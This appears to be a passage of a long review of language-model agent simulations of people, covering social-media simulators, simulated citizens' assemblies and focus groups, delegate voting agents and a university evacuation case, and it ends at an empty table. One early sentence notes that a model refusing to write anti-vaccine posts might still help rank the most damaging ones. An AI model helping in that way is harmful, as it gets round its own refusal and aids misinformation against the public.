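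These errors matter less when the simulation is used only for screening. If the ministry has ten leaflets and can test only three, the simulation just has to rank a good one in its top three, and the trial will then measure that leaflet's effect. But if the simulation ranks the best leaflet fourth, it won't be tested, and the ministry won't learn that it was the best. The ministry could guard against this by using one of the three places for a leaflet drawn at random from the eight outside the simulation's top two.

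Ranking can also be used to cause harm. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccination. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set.

Decisions that depend on the size of an effect, such as whether a programme is worth its cost, need data from people. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers to a human sample that overrepresented certain groups sometimes improved the estimate of the effect. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) made models' predictions for new studies more accurate by training the models on individual answers from 210 past experiments.

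## What happens when thousands of agents interact?

Since 2024, research teams have built simulators in which thousands of agents, and in one case a million, post, reply, travel and spend money. A few simulations roughly followed the course of real events. But the teams did not compare most of their other results with data from people, and some results depended as much on the simulated feed as on the agents reading it.

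### One round of a simulation

Most large simulators repeat the same loop. Suppose one agent is Dana, a 34-year-old nurse who follows 60 accounts on a simulated social network.

1. The program stores a profile of Dana, with her age, job, interests and the accounts she follows.
2. It updates the environment, for example by adding posts that other agents have just written.
3. It picks what Dana sees, perhaps ten posts out of thousands.
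4. It sends the profile, the posts and some of Dana's memories to a language model, which returns an action, such as reposting the third post.
5. It carries out the action, so Dana's followers may see the post in the next round.
6. It adds what Dana saw and did to her memory.

Model calls make simulating interacting agents expensive, even for a town of 25 like Park's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and how accurately each one behaves.

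*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can simulate the social media sites X and Reddit with up to a million agents. It saves money by leaving most of them inactive. Each agent has a probability of being active in each hour of the day, and the program calls the model only for agents it activates. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds short posts directly to an agent's memory without calling the model. AgentTorch covers 8.4 million people by calling the model for types of people, such as age groups, rather than for each individual, much as Simulmatics sorted voters into 480 types.

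Because of these savings, more than half of the million agents in the largest OASIS run did nothing. Ordinary agents had a 1% chance of being active at each of 60 steps, so the probability that one was never active was 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. At OASIS's usual three minutes per step, the run covered only three simulated hours but used 24 high-end graphics chips for up to a week.

### A million social media users

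Yang and colleagues compared two of their OASIS experiments with data from people. For the first, they took 198 real Twitter posts and recreated the 100 to 700 users involved in spreading each one, including their profiles, earlier posts, follow links and usual hours of activity. They then compared the simulated and real spread of each post by the number of users who spread it, its breadth and its depth. If 50 people repost a post directly, the breadth is 50 and the depth is 1. If one person reposts it, a second reposts it from the first and a third from the second, the breadth is 1 and the depth is 3.

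The simulation's normalised root-mean-square error was about 30%. It showed no consistent error in the number of users or the breadth, but its chains of reposts were too short. This is a fairly good result, though the simulation was given the real follow links and hours of activity, which contain a lot of information about who could pass a post to whom, and when.

The second comparison was with a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, in which comments started with one like, one dislike or neither. Comments that started with a like ended with similar scores whether agents or people rated them. After an initial dislike, people tended to raise the score again, whereas agents added more dislikes or fewer likes. Yang and colleagues conclude that people are more critical and that agents are more inclined to follow others.

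The ranking formula in OASIS's version of Reddit suggests another possible explanation:

score = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × (*t* − *t*₀) / 45,000

Here *u* is the number of likes, *d* the number of dislikes, *t* the time of posting in seconds and *t*₀ a fixed date in 2005. For a post written in 2024, the fraction is about 13,000. Such a post therefore scores about 13,000 with one like, 0 with no votes and about −13,000 with one dislike. If the experiment ranked its comments this way, the disliked ones would have gone to the bottom of the feed, where few agents could have offset the dislikes with likes.

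Yang and colleagues used the million-agent run to study misinformation. The same accounts posted four true news stories and an invented false version of each, and more of the agents' posts resembled the false versions. The team had no human data for comparison. It also counted any post that shared enough distinctive words with a story, so it could count posts that debunked the story along with posts that repeated it.

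### A simulated city

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates about 10,000 agents in a city with roads, jobs, shops and a social network. The agents have needs, such as food and safety, and emotions that influence their plans. The team reports 5 million interactions, but most were requests for information about the city. Each agent made 466 of these requests a day, out of about 490 interactions, and sent only nine messages to other agents.

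The hurricane experiment has the most detailed comparison with real data. The team gave 1,000 simulated residents of Columbia, South Carolina, weather updates from the days around Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The share of agents who travelled fell from 70–90% to about 30%, then recovered. Total daily trips over nine days closely followed real mobility data, with some differences at the height of the storm. The team had rescaled both curves, so the comparison tests their shape and not the number of trips. The shape is also easy to predict, because even without a simulated city, a language model can infer that people stay at home in a hurricane.

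Piao and colleagues tested basic income by running one simulation without the policy and one in which every agent received $1,000 a month. The payments raised consumption and lowered scores on a depression questionnaire. They say these results resemble those of a real trial in Texas, but they compared only the direction of the effects, which most people would have guessed.

The experiment on inflammatory messages was based on a real scandal in Xuzhou, China, where a woman was found chained up. Emotionally charged messages spread further among the agents than neutral ones. Suspending accounts that repeatedly shared them worked better than cutting the link between two agents whenever such a message passed along it. The team did not compare the spread with what happened on real social media. The advantage of suspensions may also follow from the design, because suspending an account cuts all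 its links at once.

In another experiment, six research teams competed to persuade 200 simulated residents of Beijing to travel in less polluting ways. All six succeeded, and the teams that changed the agents' stated norms most also cut emissions most. This experiment had no human comparison either, and its results may not carry over to people. In the climate experiments described earlier, agents' behaviour followed their attitudes much more closely than people's did.

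### Testing repairs to social media

Researchers outside the large platforms can rarely experiment on a real feed. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) instead tested six proposed fixes on a simulated platform. The platform's 500 agents had personas based on respondents to the American National Election Studies and could post about the news, repost and follow each other. Each version ran five times, for 10,000 steps per run.

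Even without any changes, the platform developed familiar problems. Only about 8% of follows crossed party lines, and the top 10% of users had at least three quarters of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

| Change to the platform | Followers of the most-followed user | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts in order of time, not popularity | 56 | Attention more evenly spread, but partisan users gained influence |
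| Show fewer widely reposted posts | 132 | Attention somewhat more evenly spread |
| Show more posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Show more posts that express empathy or reasoning | 168 | Partisan users lost influence, and 13% of follows crossed party lines, but attention was slightly more concentrated overall |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting, with the same divisions |
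| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

None of the fixes solved all three problems, and two made one of the problems worse. Larooij and Törnberg suggest a more basic cause than the algorithm, which is that people repost what provokes them and those reposts determine whom others discover and follow. They call their findings a starting point and did not try to match the figures of any real platform.

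They also say that the problems arose without recommendation algorithms. This is more convincing for the partisan divide than for the concentration of attention. In the unchanged version, half of every timeline consisted of popular posts by strangers, and removing that preference for popularity cut the largest following by almost three quarters. The partisan divide survived every change to the feed. We would expect some division because the personas told agents which party they supported. But hiding biographies made little difference, so the agents were not just matching biographies.

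PolicySim searches for better platform policies automatically. Huang and colleagues first trained a small language model on how real Twitter users responded to events. They then trained it to prefer a real user's response to one generated by a model. The trained agents chose the same kind of action as the real user, such as posting or reposting, 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the untrained model and 36% for random choices.

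A program called a contextual bandit then decided which posts to show to which agents. It mostly repeats choices that have earned high rewards, but sometimes tries others in case they are better. In one test, it was rewarded when supporters and opponents of anti-abortion laws interacted without toxic language. The share of interactions between agents with opposing views rose from 4% to 56%, and toxicity fell by about 30%. In another test, 20% of agents started by posting a false claim, and the program controlled how widely each agent's posts appeared. The claim reached 24% of agents, compared with 40% without the program and 26% with a simpler search method.

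The team measured all these gains inside the simulator. As a side effect, the first policy moved the average opinion from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, towards support for anti-abortion laws. A platform that copied it could shift political opinion while trying to encourage conversation.

An automatic search can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. If the agents are unrealistically polite to their opponents, the search will settle on a policy of bringing opponents together as often as possible, because that earns high rewards. On a real platform, the same policy might start quarrels.

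### When the feed decides the result

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that a simulation's results can depend mostly on the rules for how agents interact, when they act and what they know at the start. OASIS provides some evidence for this. When Yang and colleagues removed its recommendation system, posts spread much less. When they made every agent equally likely to be active at all times, instead of using users' real hours of activity, the simulation matched the real spread of posts less well.

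*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, November 2026) shows how strong the effect of the feed can be. The study used OASIS to test ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. Its 13,835 agents read real posts rather than each other's, in feeds of 40 at a time.

| Change to the feed | News posts liked, shared etc. per step |
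|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Two news posts added at random positions | 0.23 |
| Two news posts added under a celebrity's name | 0.35 |
| Four news posts added at random positions | 0.36 |
| Two news posts added in first and third place | 1.62 |

Putting news at the top had by far the largest effect, but this may be due mostly to the position rather than the news. In the unchanged feed, 70% of the agents' responses went to the first three posts, and the first post did equally well whether or not it was news. People also prefer the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may favour the beginning. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of this effect.

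They also compared the effect of adding news with a field experiment on YouTube by Yu and colleagues (2024). In that experiment, each extra percentage point of news in people's feeds raised the share of news in what they watched by 1.36 points. The corresponding increase for the agents was 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four. An agent that picked posts at random would show an increase of 1 point, because its choices would mirror the feed. People exceeded that baseline by 0.36 points, and the agents exceeded it by 0.33 with two added posts and 0.11 with four, so the match with four posts is poor.

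### Agreement, truth and polarisation

Agents can also drift towards agreement. Cau and colleagues (2025) had agents without distinct personalities debate over many rounds, and their opinions converged. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) attributes the convergence to an imbalance in how readily the agents accepted and rejected what others said, rather than to flattery.

In AgentSociety's gun-control experiment, 89% of the agents who received persuasive messages only from the other side became more moderate and 11% changed sides, so none held firm or became more extreme. Piao and colleagues suggest that exposure to opposing views could reduce polarisation. They had no human data on this, and Bail and colleagues (2018) found that such exposure on social media can increase polarisation.

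A related problem is that agents can drift towards the facts encoded in the model. Li and colleagues cite evidence that models tend towards accurate information whatever persona they are assigned. When OASIS agents read posts that contradicted known facts, they disagreed more strongly in their comments in a population of 10,000 than in one of 100. Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, but it could be a serious flaw in a study of rumours. A simulated rumour may die out only because it contradicts information encoded in the model, when real people would have passed it on.

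Some simulated populations do polarise, though their instructions often explain part of the result. When the gun-control agents received messages only from their own side, 52% became more extreme, compared with 39% of agents who talked among themselves. The researchers had created this echo chamber, so the experiment tested how agents react to one, not whether they would form one.

In OASIS, 196 agents discussed whether a writer called Halen should risk attempting a great novel or keep writing ordinary ones. Their advice became more cautious over 80 steps, especially when they ran on a model without safety training. This direction was unsurprising because the prompts had given them cautious views at the start, though they had not been told to become more cautious. It is unclear whether the discussion caused the change, because OASIS does not report a comparison group that answered the same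 question repeatedly without discussing it. Another language model judged which advice was more cautious, and no people took part for comparison.

In PolicySim's simulation of opinion after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the agents' opinions also moved apart, and a recommendation system that showed them posts similar to their own earlier posts widened the gap. The researchers chose the news items to shift opinion. They judged the changes in average opinion against the trajectory they expected, not against polls.

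Bin Tareaf ran 991 simulations of 100 agents each, using six language models and six contested topics, and varied the mix of personalities. When personalities were similar, agents ended up with similar opinions and rarely heard others. When personalities were diverse, opinions differed more, but the agents were less divided into camps. A simulation can therefore look more or less polarised depending on whether the researcher measures the spread of opinions or the separation between camps.

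The feed in these simulations favoured like-minded authors. Opinions ran from −3 to 3, and part of a post's interest score was 1 minus one-sixth of the difference between the reader's and author's opinions. For a reader at 2, this part would be 0.83 if the author was at 3 and 0.17 if the author was at −3. The formula encouraged camps to form, but it cannot by itself explain the differences between populations, because all of them used it. Some of those differences could come from the personality profiles, since an agent with a disagreeable profile has more or less been told to disagree.

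### Many agents, one observation

Agents that talk to each other share a history, so their answers may no longer be separate pieces of evidence. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with groups of eight copies of the same model. Half of each group received one brief on how to divide a budget, and half received another. In some runs, the copies then discussed the budget in pairs for 30 rounds, always with copies that had the same brief, while in others they had no discussion. All the copies took a short Big Five personality test before and after.

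Agents' test answers changed more when they discussed the budget, even though the test was unrelated to it. Across the five traits, their scores changed by a total of 1.68 points in one budget scenario and 1.63 in the other, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 without discussion. Five other models also showed larger changes after discussion, on average across the two scenarios.

In another set of runs, each copy wrote about the budget by itself, with as many model calls as in the discussions. The scores changed by 1.45 and 1.43 points, so about three quarters of the extra change occurred without a partner. The remaining difference could be due to chance. The study's title therefore emphasizes social interaction more than this control supports, since building up a long history of text seems to change an agent even without a partner.

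How much shared history matters for the statistics depends on how alike it makes the agents in a run. If ρ is the correlation between agents in the same run, *n* agents are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The highest correlation that Zheng and colleagues found on the personality test was about 0.13, at which eight agents provide as much information as about four independent ones (8 / 1.91). At the same correlation, 10,000 agents would be equivalent to about eight independent ones, and adding more would hardly help. The correlation was around zero or below in some of the tests, and it would probably be lower in a large network where most agents never meet. But a researcher with only one run cannot tell how much a second run would have differed.

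Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend counting each interacting population as one observation, however many agents it contains. By that standard, AgentSociety's basic-income experiment compared just two observations. Larooij and Törnberg had only 500 agents, but they ran every version of their platform five times, so they could see how much the results varied by chance.

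## Can agents rehearse a public deliberation?

In a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people hears evidence on a public issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. Assemblies are slow and expensive, which makes simulating them appealing. An official might want to forecast what an assembly would recommend, an organiser might want to test the rules before the members arrive, and a citizen who can't attend might want an agent to speak or vote instead. Agents have had some success at predicting which policies people prefer, but they have been much less convincing at discussion, where people are supposed to influence each other.

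### Forecasting the conclusion

The largest recent test of policy forecasts concerns governments, not assemblies. For *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,260 AI policies, such as bills and national strategies, and 711 expert analyses. In their test bed, PolicyCast, a language model receives evidence dated before each decision and predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether those affected will gain or lose.

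The team compared three ways of predicting gains and losses for 34 kinds of stakeholder, such as chipmakers, under 153 policies. The first used one prompt for all the stakeholders, the second gave each stakeholder its own agent, and the third also had those agents read each other's answers and revise their own once. The scoring gives gains and losses equal weight, so always predicting the more common of the two scores only 0.39 out of 1.

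The single prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than the separate agents with all three models. Letting the agents read each other's answers changed their scores by at most 0.02. The best score, 0.77, came from GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021. The policies dated from 2024 or later, so memorization probably explains little of that score.

Longer discussions didn't help either. In a test on 20 policies, 20 rounds of messages between chosen partners lowered one model's score by 0.09. A debate left the score unchanged, mainly because the agents revised only 4% of their answers.

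Agents sometimes acted on each other's proposals, so Le and colleagues tested whether the arguments had persuaded them. They took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted a proposal and restarted the agent from the same point with different prompts.

| What the agent received | Took the proposed action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action named as an available option | 40.5% |

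The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the pitch clearly added little. An organiser who used such agents to find out which arguments would sway an assembly might learn only which options the prompt had mentioned. Instructions mattered just as much in a simulation of American chip export controls. At first, none of 77 coalitions linked American and Chinese actors. After the team told agents to include a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 did.

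PolicyCast's scores measure agreement with experts rather than what the policies did, because another language model extracted the correct answers for the 34 stakeholders from expert analyses. In a check of the background events for 50 policies, 229 events had citations to analyses published after the bill's date. The events may have happened earlier, but a later writer could have chosen them with hindsight. The three models are also old, and newer ones might argue better.

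Agents can also summarise a group's views. For the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built agents from Swiss lawmakers' records and had each party's agents draft joint statements on twelve proposals that later went to a popular vote. The statements often covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications did, mainly for left and centre parties. But official communications are a weak baseline for this comparison, because a party usually wants them to present a single position.

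### Trying out the rules

An organiser can test an assembly's rules without knowing its verdict. In *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues propose building a simulated assembly from data on a community's demographics, online discussions and voting. The organiser would first simulate a past event, such as a vote on a city budget, and adjust the model until it matched what happened. The organiser would then change one rule at a time.

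The rules for the stage before the discussion cover how to recruit and brief members. Those for the discussion itself cover matters such as the number of sessions, speaking time, the facilitator's role, and whether to seek consensus or take a majority vote. Novelli and colleagues recommend analysing real data on the last stage, when an assembly publishes its report and follows up on it, instead of simulating it, because the interactions at that stage depend so heavily on context.

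Recruitment is probably the easiest part to simulate. Suppose a city invites 1,000 residents at random, half of them graduates. If 10% of the graduates and 4% of the others accept, the assembly will have 50 graduates and 20 non-graduates. The organiser can correct this imbalance by inviting more non-graduates, and needs only acceptance rates from earlier assemblies to work out how many.

Predicting whether a second day of discussion would make members less polarised is much harder. It requires estimating the effect of a treatment on people who influence each other, which is where the simulations of classic social experiments did worst. Matching a past assembly offers limited reassurance, because many different models could reproduce one result and still give different predictions about a new rule. The proposal is a commentary, and most of its examples describe what a simulation might find.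 It does cite a 2022 agent-based model in which several rounds of discussion worked better than information alone, but each further round helped less and polarisation fell little.

### Simulated focus groups

Political parties use focus groups, which are smaller discussions where typically six to ten people talk about a topic while researchers observe. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a party could use a simulated focus group, based first on the party's purpose and then on how much harm a wrong result could do.

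| Purpose | Internal learning only | Limited, reversible decisions | High stakes, such as paid advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare messages or scenarios | Simple personas or agents based on voter data | Agents based on voter data, with a check by real people | A check by real people is compulsory, and real groups or experiments must support any decision to go ahead |
| Learn how voters form views together | Human group | Human group | Human group |

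The bottom row never changes because the party wants to observe something that Novelli and colleagues think current agents cannot reproduce. Agents tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned characters and leave out minority views. In an earlier study they cite, simulated focus groups repeated opinions and soon stopped producing new ones. AI can still help plan a human group or analyse what its members said.

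In one invented example, a party has three messages for swing voters. It uses agents based on survey data to rule some out, then holds three live groups before investing further. Like screening leaflets before a trial, this risks discarding the best message.

The top row reflects the assumption that agents based on more data about real voters are safer to rely on. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence is mixed. Verasight's simulated respondents became less accurate on some questions when given more information about the people they represented. A party would therefore need to test its agents on the kind of question it wants to ask, however much data went into them.

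Novelli and colleagues also worry that a faction inside the party could rerun a simulation until it gets the result it wants. They add that if staff always choose simulations because they take hours rather than weeks, they may lose the skill of interpreting real conversations, such as telling polite agreement from enthusiasm.

### Voting for an absent citizen

Augmented democracy, which César Hidalgo introduced in 2018, would give each citizen a software agent that could express views on individual policies, so citizens would no longer have to choose between whole party programmes. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested part of the idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024).

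During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers visited a website that showed them pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The 67 proposals made 2,211 possible pairs, and the average volunteer judged about 33 of them.

The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict those of the other half. The best model, a version of Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same programme, where the bundle rule makes no prediction.

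In this test, the models received a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, but none of the volunteer's choices. They would therefore predict identical votes for two left-wing 26-year-old men from Rio with master's degrees. That is closer to predicting a type of voter than to representing a citizen. Even the best model would cast about 23 of every 100 votes against the person's wishes.

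For the group as a whole, the researchers calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. They compared the win rates in small samples with those among all 267 volunteers, using R², the square of the correlation. A random 5% of volunteers, or about 13 people, gave an R² of about 30%. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised it to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only about 7 to 10 percentage points, so the method is most useful when there are very few real answers. The results describe only these volunteers, not Brazilians in general.

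All six models predicted left-wing volunteers' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists. In a close vote, this uneven accuracy could produce the wrong winner.

Some models also gave different answers when the two proposals swapped places. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not ready for full systems of this kind. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024. Current ones may be more accurate, but they would still need to be about equally accurate for every side.

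### Agents that join the discussion

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where agents already take part in discussions for absent users. An agent interviews its user and saves notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for the user, propose a joint statement and rank the statements other agents have proposed. A voting rule combines the rankings to choose the winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written.

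By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a general record of someone's views is a poor substitute for asking them about the issue.

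Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, but some may never have looked, and the right to correct an agent does little to protect people who don't use it.

The winning statements were closer to the agents' views than those from the other methods, but two AI judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A statement that names a deadline or says who will pay gives some agents a reason to reject it.

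### Predicting a group's range of views

Before anyone uses a model to represent a group, they could test whether it can predict how opinions vary within the group. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes such a test. The model receives a group's demographic profile and the group's answers to some survey questions, then predicts what share of the group will choose each answer to another question. For example, it might receive young urban American women's answers about emotional bonds with pets and fictional characters, then predict their answers about bonds with chatbots.

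The framework compares the whole predicted distribution of answers with the real one, not just the most common answer. It also tests whether the model uses new information about a group well and whether it performs equally well across groups.

The Collective Intelligence Project planned to publish a leaderboard, but its announcement contains no scores. Neither do eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) or WAPOR's notice of a February 2026 webinar on the framework. The framework is a reasonable test design, but so far it provides no evidence that any model passes.

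The survey data also limit how small a group the pilot can test. The pilot uses Global Dialogues, which surveys about 1,000 people at a time across 50 to 70 countries. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) scores these surveys above 0.97 out of 1 for gender balance but only 0.34 for the combination of country, gender and age. If a group has 20 respondents and half choose an answer, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a model could differ from the survey result by that much and still be right about the wider group.

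### Changing minds and owning the outcome

A more basic objection applies even to accurate agents. Low and colleagues point out that deliberation is supposed to both combine people's preferences and change them through an exchange of reasons. People may also accept a decision more readily if they helped make it.

A woman might oppose a night shelter on her street but support it, with conditions, after an evening with its staff. If her agent votes on her present views, it will vote no, and the discussion will have been pointless for her. If it correctly predicts her change of mind, it will vote yes on her behalf for a shelter she still opposes. Better prediction cannot solve this, because she still won't have heard the reasons that would change her mind.

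The best argument for delegating to an agent is that most people never get a seat in an assembly and may otherwise have no say at all. Some people seem open to the idea. Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 37% of Global Dialogues respondents thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Voters in the Japanese city of Tama were less keen. A candidate there who promised an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022, according to Gudiño-Rosero. An assembly could still use an agent's opinion to learn of a view that nobody in the room holds, without counting it as a vote.

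Rehearsal is easier to defend. Novelli and colleagues say they want to test procedures, not replace real communities. If the assembly still meets, its members can change their minds and regard the result as their own. This answers the objection in principle, but agents that follow whichever option the prompt names, or hardly revise their answers in a debate, are a poor guide to how members will respond to each other. They may still reveal that a briefing paper is confusing or that no invited expert can answer an obvious question, and the organiser can check such problems without trusting the simulation.

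A rehearsal can also lead the organiser to settle questions before the assembly meets. If the agents show no interest in one of four options and the organiser drops it, the real members will never discuss it. Letting members add their own options would reduce this risk. An official who has a cheap simulated verdict may also see little reason to pay for the real assembly. eWEEK warns of this kind of substitution and argues that simulated publics should not replace public input required by law.

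## Have simulations changed public policy, and should they?

In 2025 an emergency team at an American university changed its evacuation procedures after working with a simulation of its graduation ceremony. This is the best-documented case of officials acting on a simulation with language-model agents. However, a university is not a government, and one of the officials said the changes weren't policy. Researchers have also built simulators for neighbourhood committees and municipalities, but report no decision that changed as a result. Critics want officials to meet strict conditions before relying on such tools. Others argue that a simulation can help officials explore possible outcomes even if it cannot forecast which one will occur.

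### A prototype that nobody could check

In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), Carnegie Mellon University researchers Li, Das and Shirado describe working with the emergency team from May 2024 to August 2025. The team's five core members included the directors responsible for disaster recovery, the university's reputation and its social media.

For annual events, the team usually started with the previous year's plan and improved it from experience. Afterwards it wrote an "after-action report" on what had worked and what had failed. It also held tabletop exercises, in which people sit round a map and talk through an emergency. One member complained that these exercises deal with "a kind of blank human", because participants assume the whole crowd will behave the same way.

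The officials knew about agent-based evacuation models but had never used one, because they doubted that such models could capture the details of their situation. They did not promise to act on the new project's results.

In early interviews, the officials said they worried about students misreading emergency announcements and spreading rumours online. The researchers therefore built a prototype with 100 agents playing students. The agents received a lockdown announcement, and each could do nothing, pass on information or leave. Every message went to a random 70% of the agents.

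The officials agreed that the problem was important but doubted that the prototype would help, because they had nothing to compare it with. In a real emergency, much of the discussion happens in private online channels or among people overseas, where the team cannot see it. The officials and researchers decided to simulate an evacuation of the graduation ceremony instead. The ceremony happens every year, and anyone in the stadium can watch the crowd leave.

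This made the simulation easier to check, but it left the officials' original question about rumours unanswered. Like that one, many of the questions officials most want simulations to answer are hard because nobody has a good record of what happened last time.

### From 500 students to 13,000 people

The simulation grew as officials and researchers discovered what was missing from it.

| Agents | What the simulation covered | What it left out |
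|---|---|---|
| 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium | Aisles and bottlenecks, disabled people, volunteers, the real wording of announcements |
| 3,000 | Students and volunteers in a stadium with aisles and bottlenecks | Families |
| 13,000 | Students, relatives, friends and volunteers in the stadium's real layout | Behaviour observed in an emergency |

The officials rarely mentioned such omissions in interviews but noticed them immediately when they saw the simulation on screen. When all the agents in an early version moved at the same speed, one official asked about people who would need a ramp. Li and colleagues conclude that showing experts a crude simulation can be a good way to interview them, because seeing a mistake reminds them of things they know but hadn't thought to say.

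The version with 3,000 agents was the first to affect the team's work. The director for disaster recovery saw that crowds formed well before students reached the exits, because those heading for distant exits collided on the way, so volunteers standing at the exits would be too late to help. The team showed recordings of the simulation to volunteers training for the 2025 ceremony so they could see where congestion was likely.

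In May 2025 the researchers went to the ceremony and watched the real crowd leave. More than half of the people there were relatives and friends of the graduates. Many students went to look for their families, and the worst congestion formed near the family seats. The simulation had contained no families, so the volunteers had trained with recordings that left out most of the crowd and the main cause of its congestion.

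The researchers then built the version with 13,000 agents. About 2,000 of the nearly 3,000 students had between one and eight guests each, 800 came in groups of student friends, and 128 came alone. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 set each agent's destination and wrote its messages to its group. A separate program with fixed rules moved the agents through the stadium and slowed them in dense crowds. For example, a graduate might read the announcement, write to her parents and walk to their seats before all three headed for an exit.

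In June the officials compared an ordinary departure in the simulation with their experience of the ceremony. The director for disaster recovery said the simulated departure matched the 20 minutes the real crowd had taken, and this gave the team "some baseline trust". After that, the officials were willing to use the simulation for emergencies that had never happened.

### The extra exit

In August 2025 the researchers simulated a storm and a bomb threat, and measured how long 80% of the agents took to get out, a threshold the team already used. In the storm, moving the volunteers or directing more people to the south exit made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner, close to where students and families got in each other's way, cut the time by 23%. Opening that exit also helped in the bomb threat, unless the bomb was near it.

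The researchers and officials drew up three proposals, and the officials adopted two. Volunteers would learn to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat affected only part of the stadium, and the team would use different procedures for different kinds of emergency. The third proposal, to open the northwest exit, went to a feasibility review, the university's normal procedure for infrastructure changes. In its after-action report, the team committed to using the simulation for further planning and training.

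The director for disaster recovery described the results as "process changes, not policy". The director sees protecting life and property as the policy, and the procedures as ways of carrying it out. The team could easily change its own training, but local police take command in a bomb threat or a shooting, which limited how far the team could put the new procedures into practice.

Only the proposal still under review depended on the 23% figure. The two that officials adopted make sense even if every number in the simulation is wrong, since a storm and a bomb obviously call for different responses. It is hard to know how much the simulation contributed, because the team spent 16 months discussing evacuations with researchers and might have thought of both changes anyway. There was no team working without a simulation for comparison.

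### What the ceremony could confirm

The comparison with the ceremony tested how a crowd leaves when nothing is wrong. The researchers did not observe an evacuation under threat or test whether the new procedures make people safer, which Li and colleagues consider the question that ultimately matters.

Even the test of ordinary departures was not out-of-sample. The researchers had added the families to correct the simulation against the May ceremony, and the officials judged the corrected version against that same ceremony and their memories of earlier ones. Leaving the simulation unchanged and comparing it with the next year's crowd would have been a harder test. The officials also judged the match mainly by eye and by the total time, so a simulation with the wrong flow at each exit might still have satisfied them.

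A more serious problem is that an ordinary departure and an emergency test different parts of the program. How fast people walk and where they queue depends largely on the fixed rules and the map. What they do after an alarm depends on the language model, and an ordinary departure doesn't test this. A simulation could reproduce the 20 minutes exactly and still be wrong about whether people run, freeze or go back for their children.

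The result for the northwest exit may be more reliable, because an extra exit near the worst congestion should help as long as people use it. But if so, a conventional crowd model might have produced the same result. Li and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

They think such simulations are most likely to be worth the effort when officials can observe a recurring event, have the power to change something about it, and can discuss the results in practical terms. Staffing a hospital for predictable busy periods would qualify, but long-term climate adaptation and national security strategy probably would not. They said they knew of no earlier case in which policymakers had made such simulations part of their work.

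### Three other simulators for officials

Other researchers have built tools for similar purposes. *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Onelink-Community, which simulates the residents of a Chinese neighbourhood. *Towards an LLM-powered Social Digital Twinning Platform* (Gürcan, Falck and colleagues, 2025) simulates pupils who leave school early in the Norwegian municipality of Kragerø. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) lets emergency planners change a simulation while it is running.

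The table shows separately whether a developer demonstrated a tool, whether officials used it, and whether it changed a decision, because each step can happen without the next.

| Simulator | What the developers demonstrated | Deployment | Reported effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
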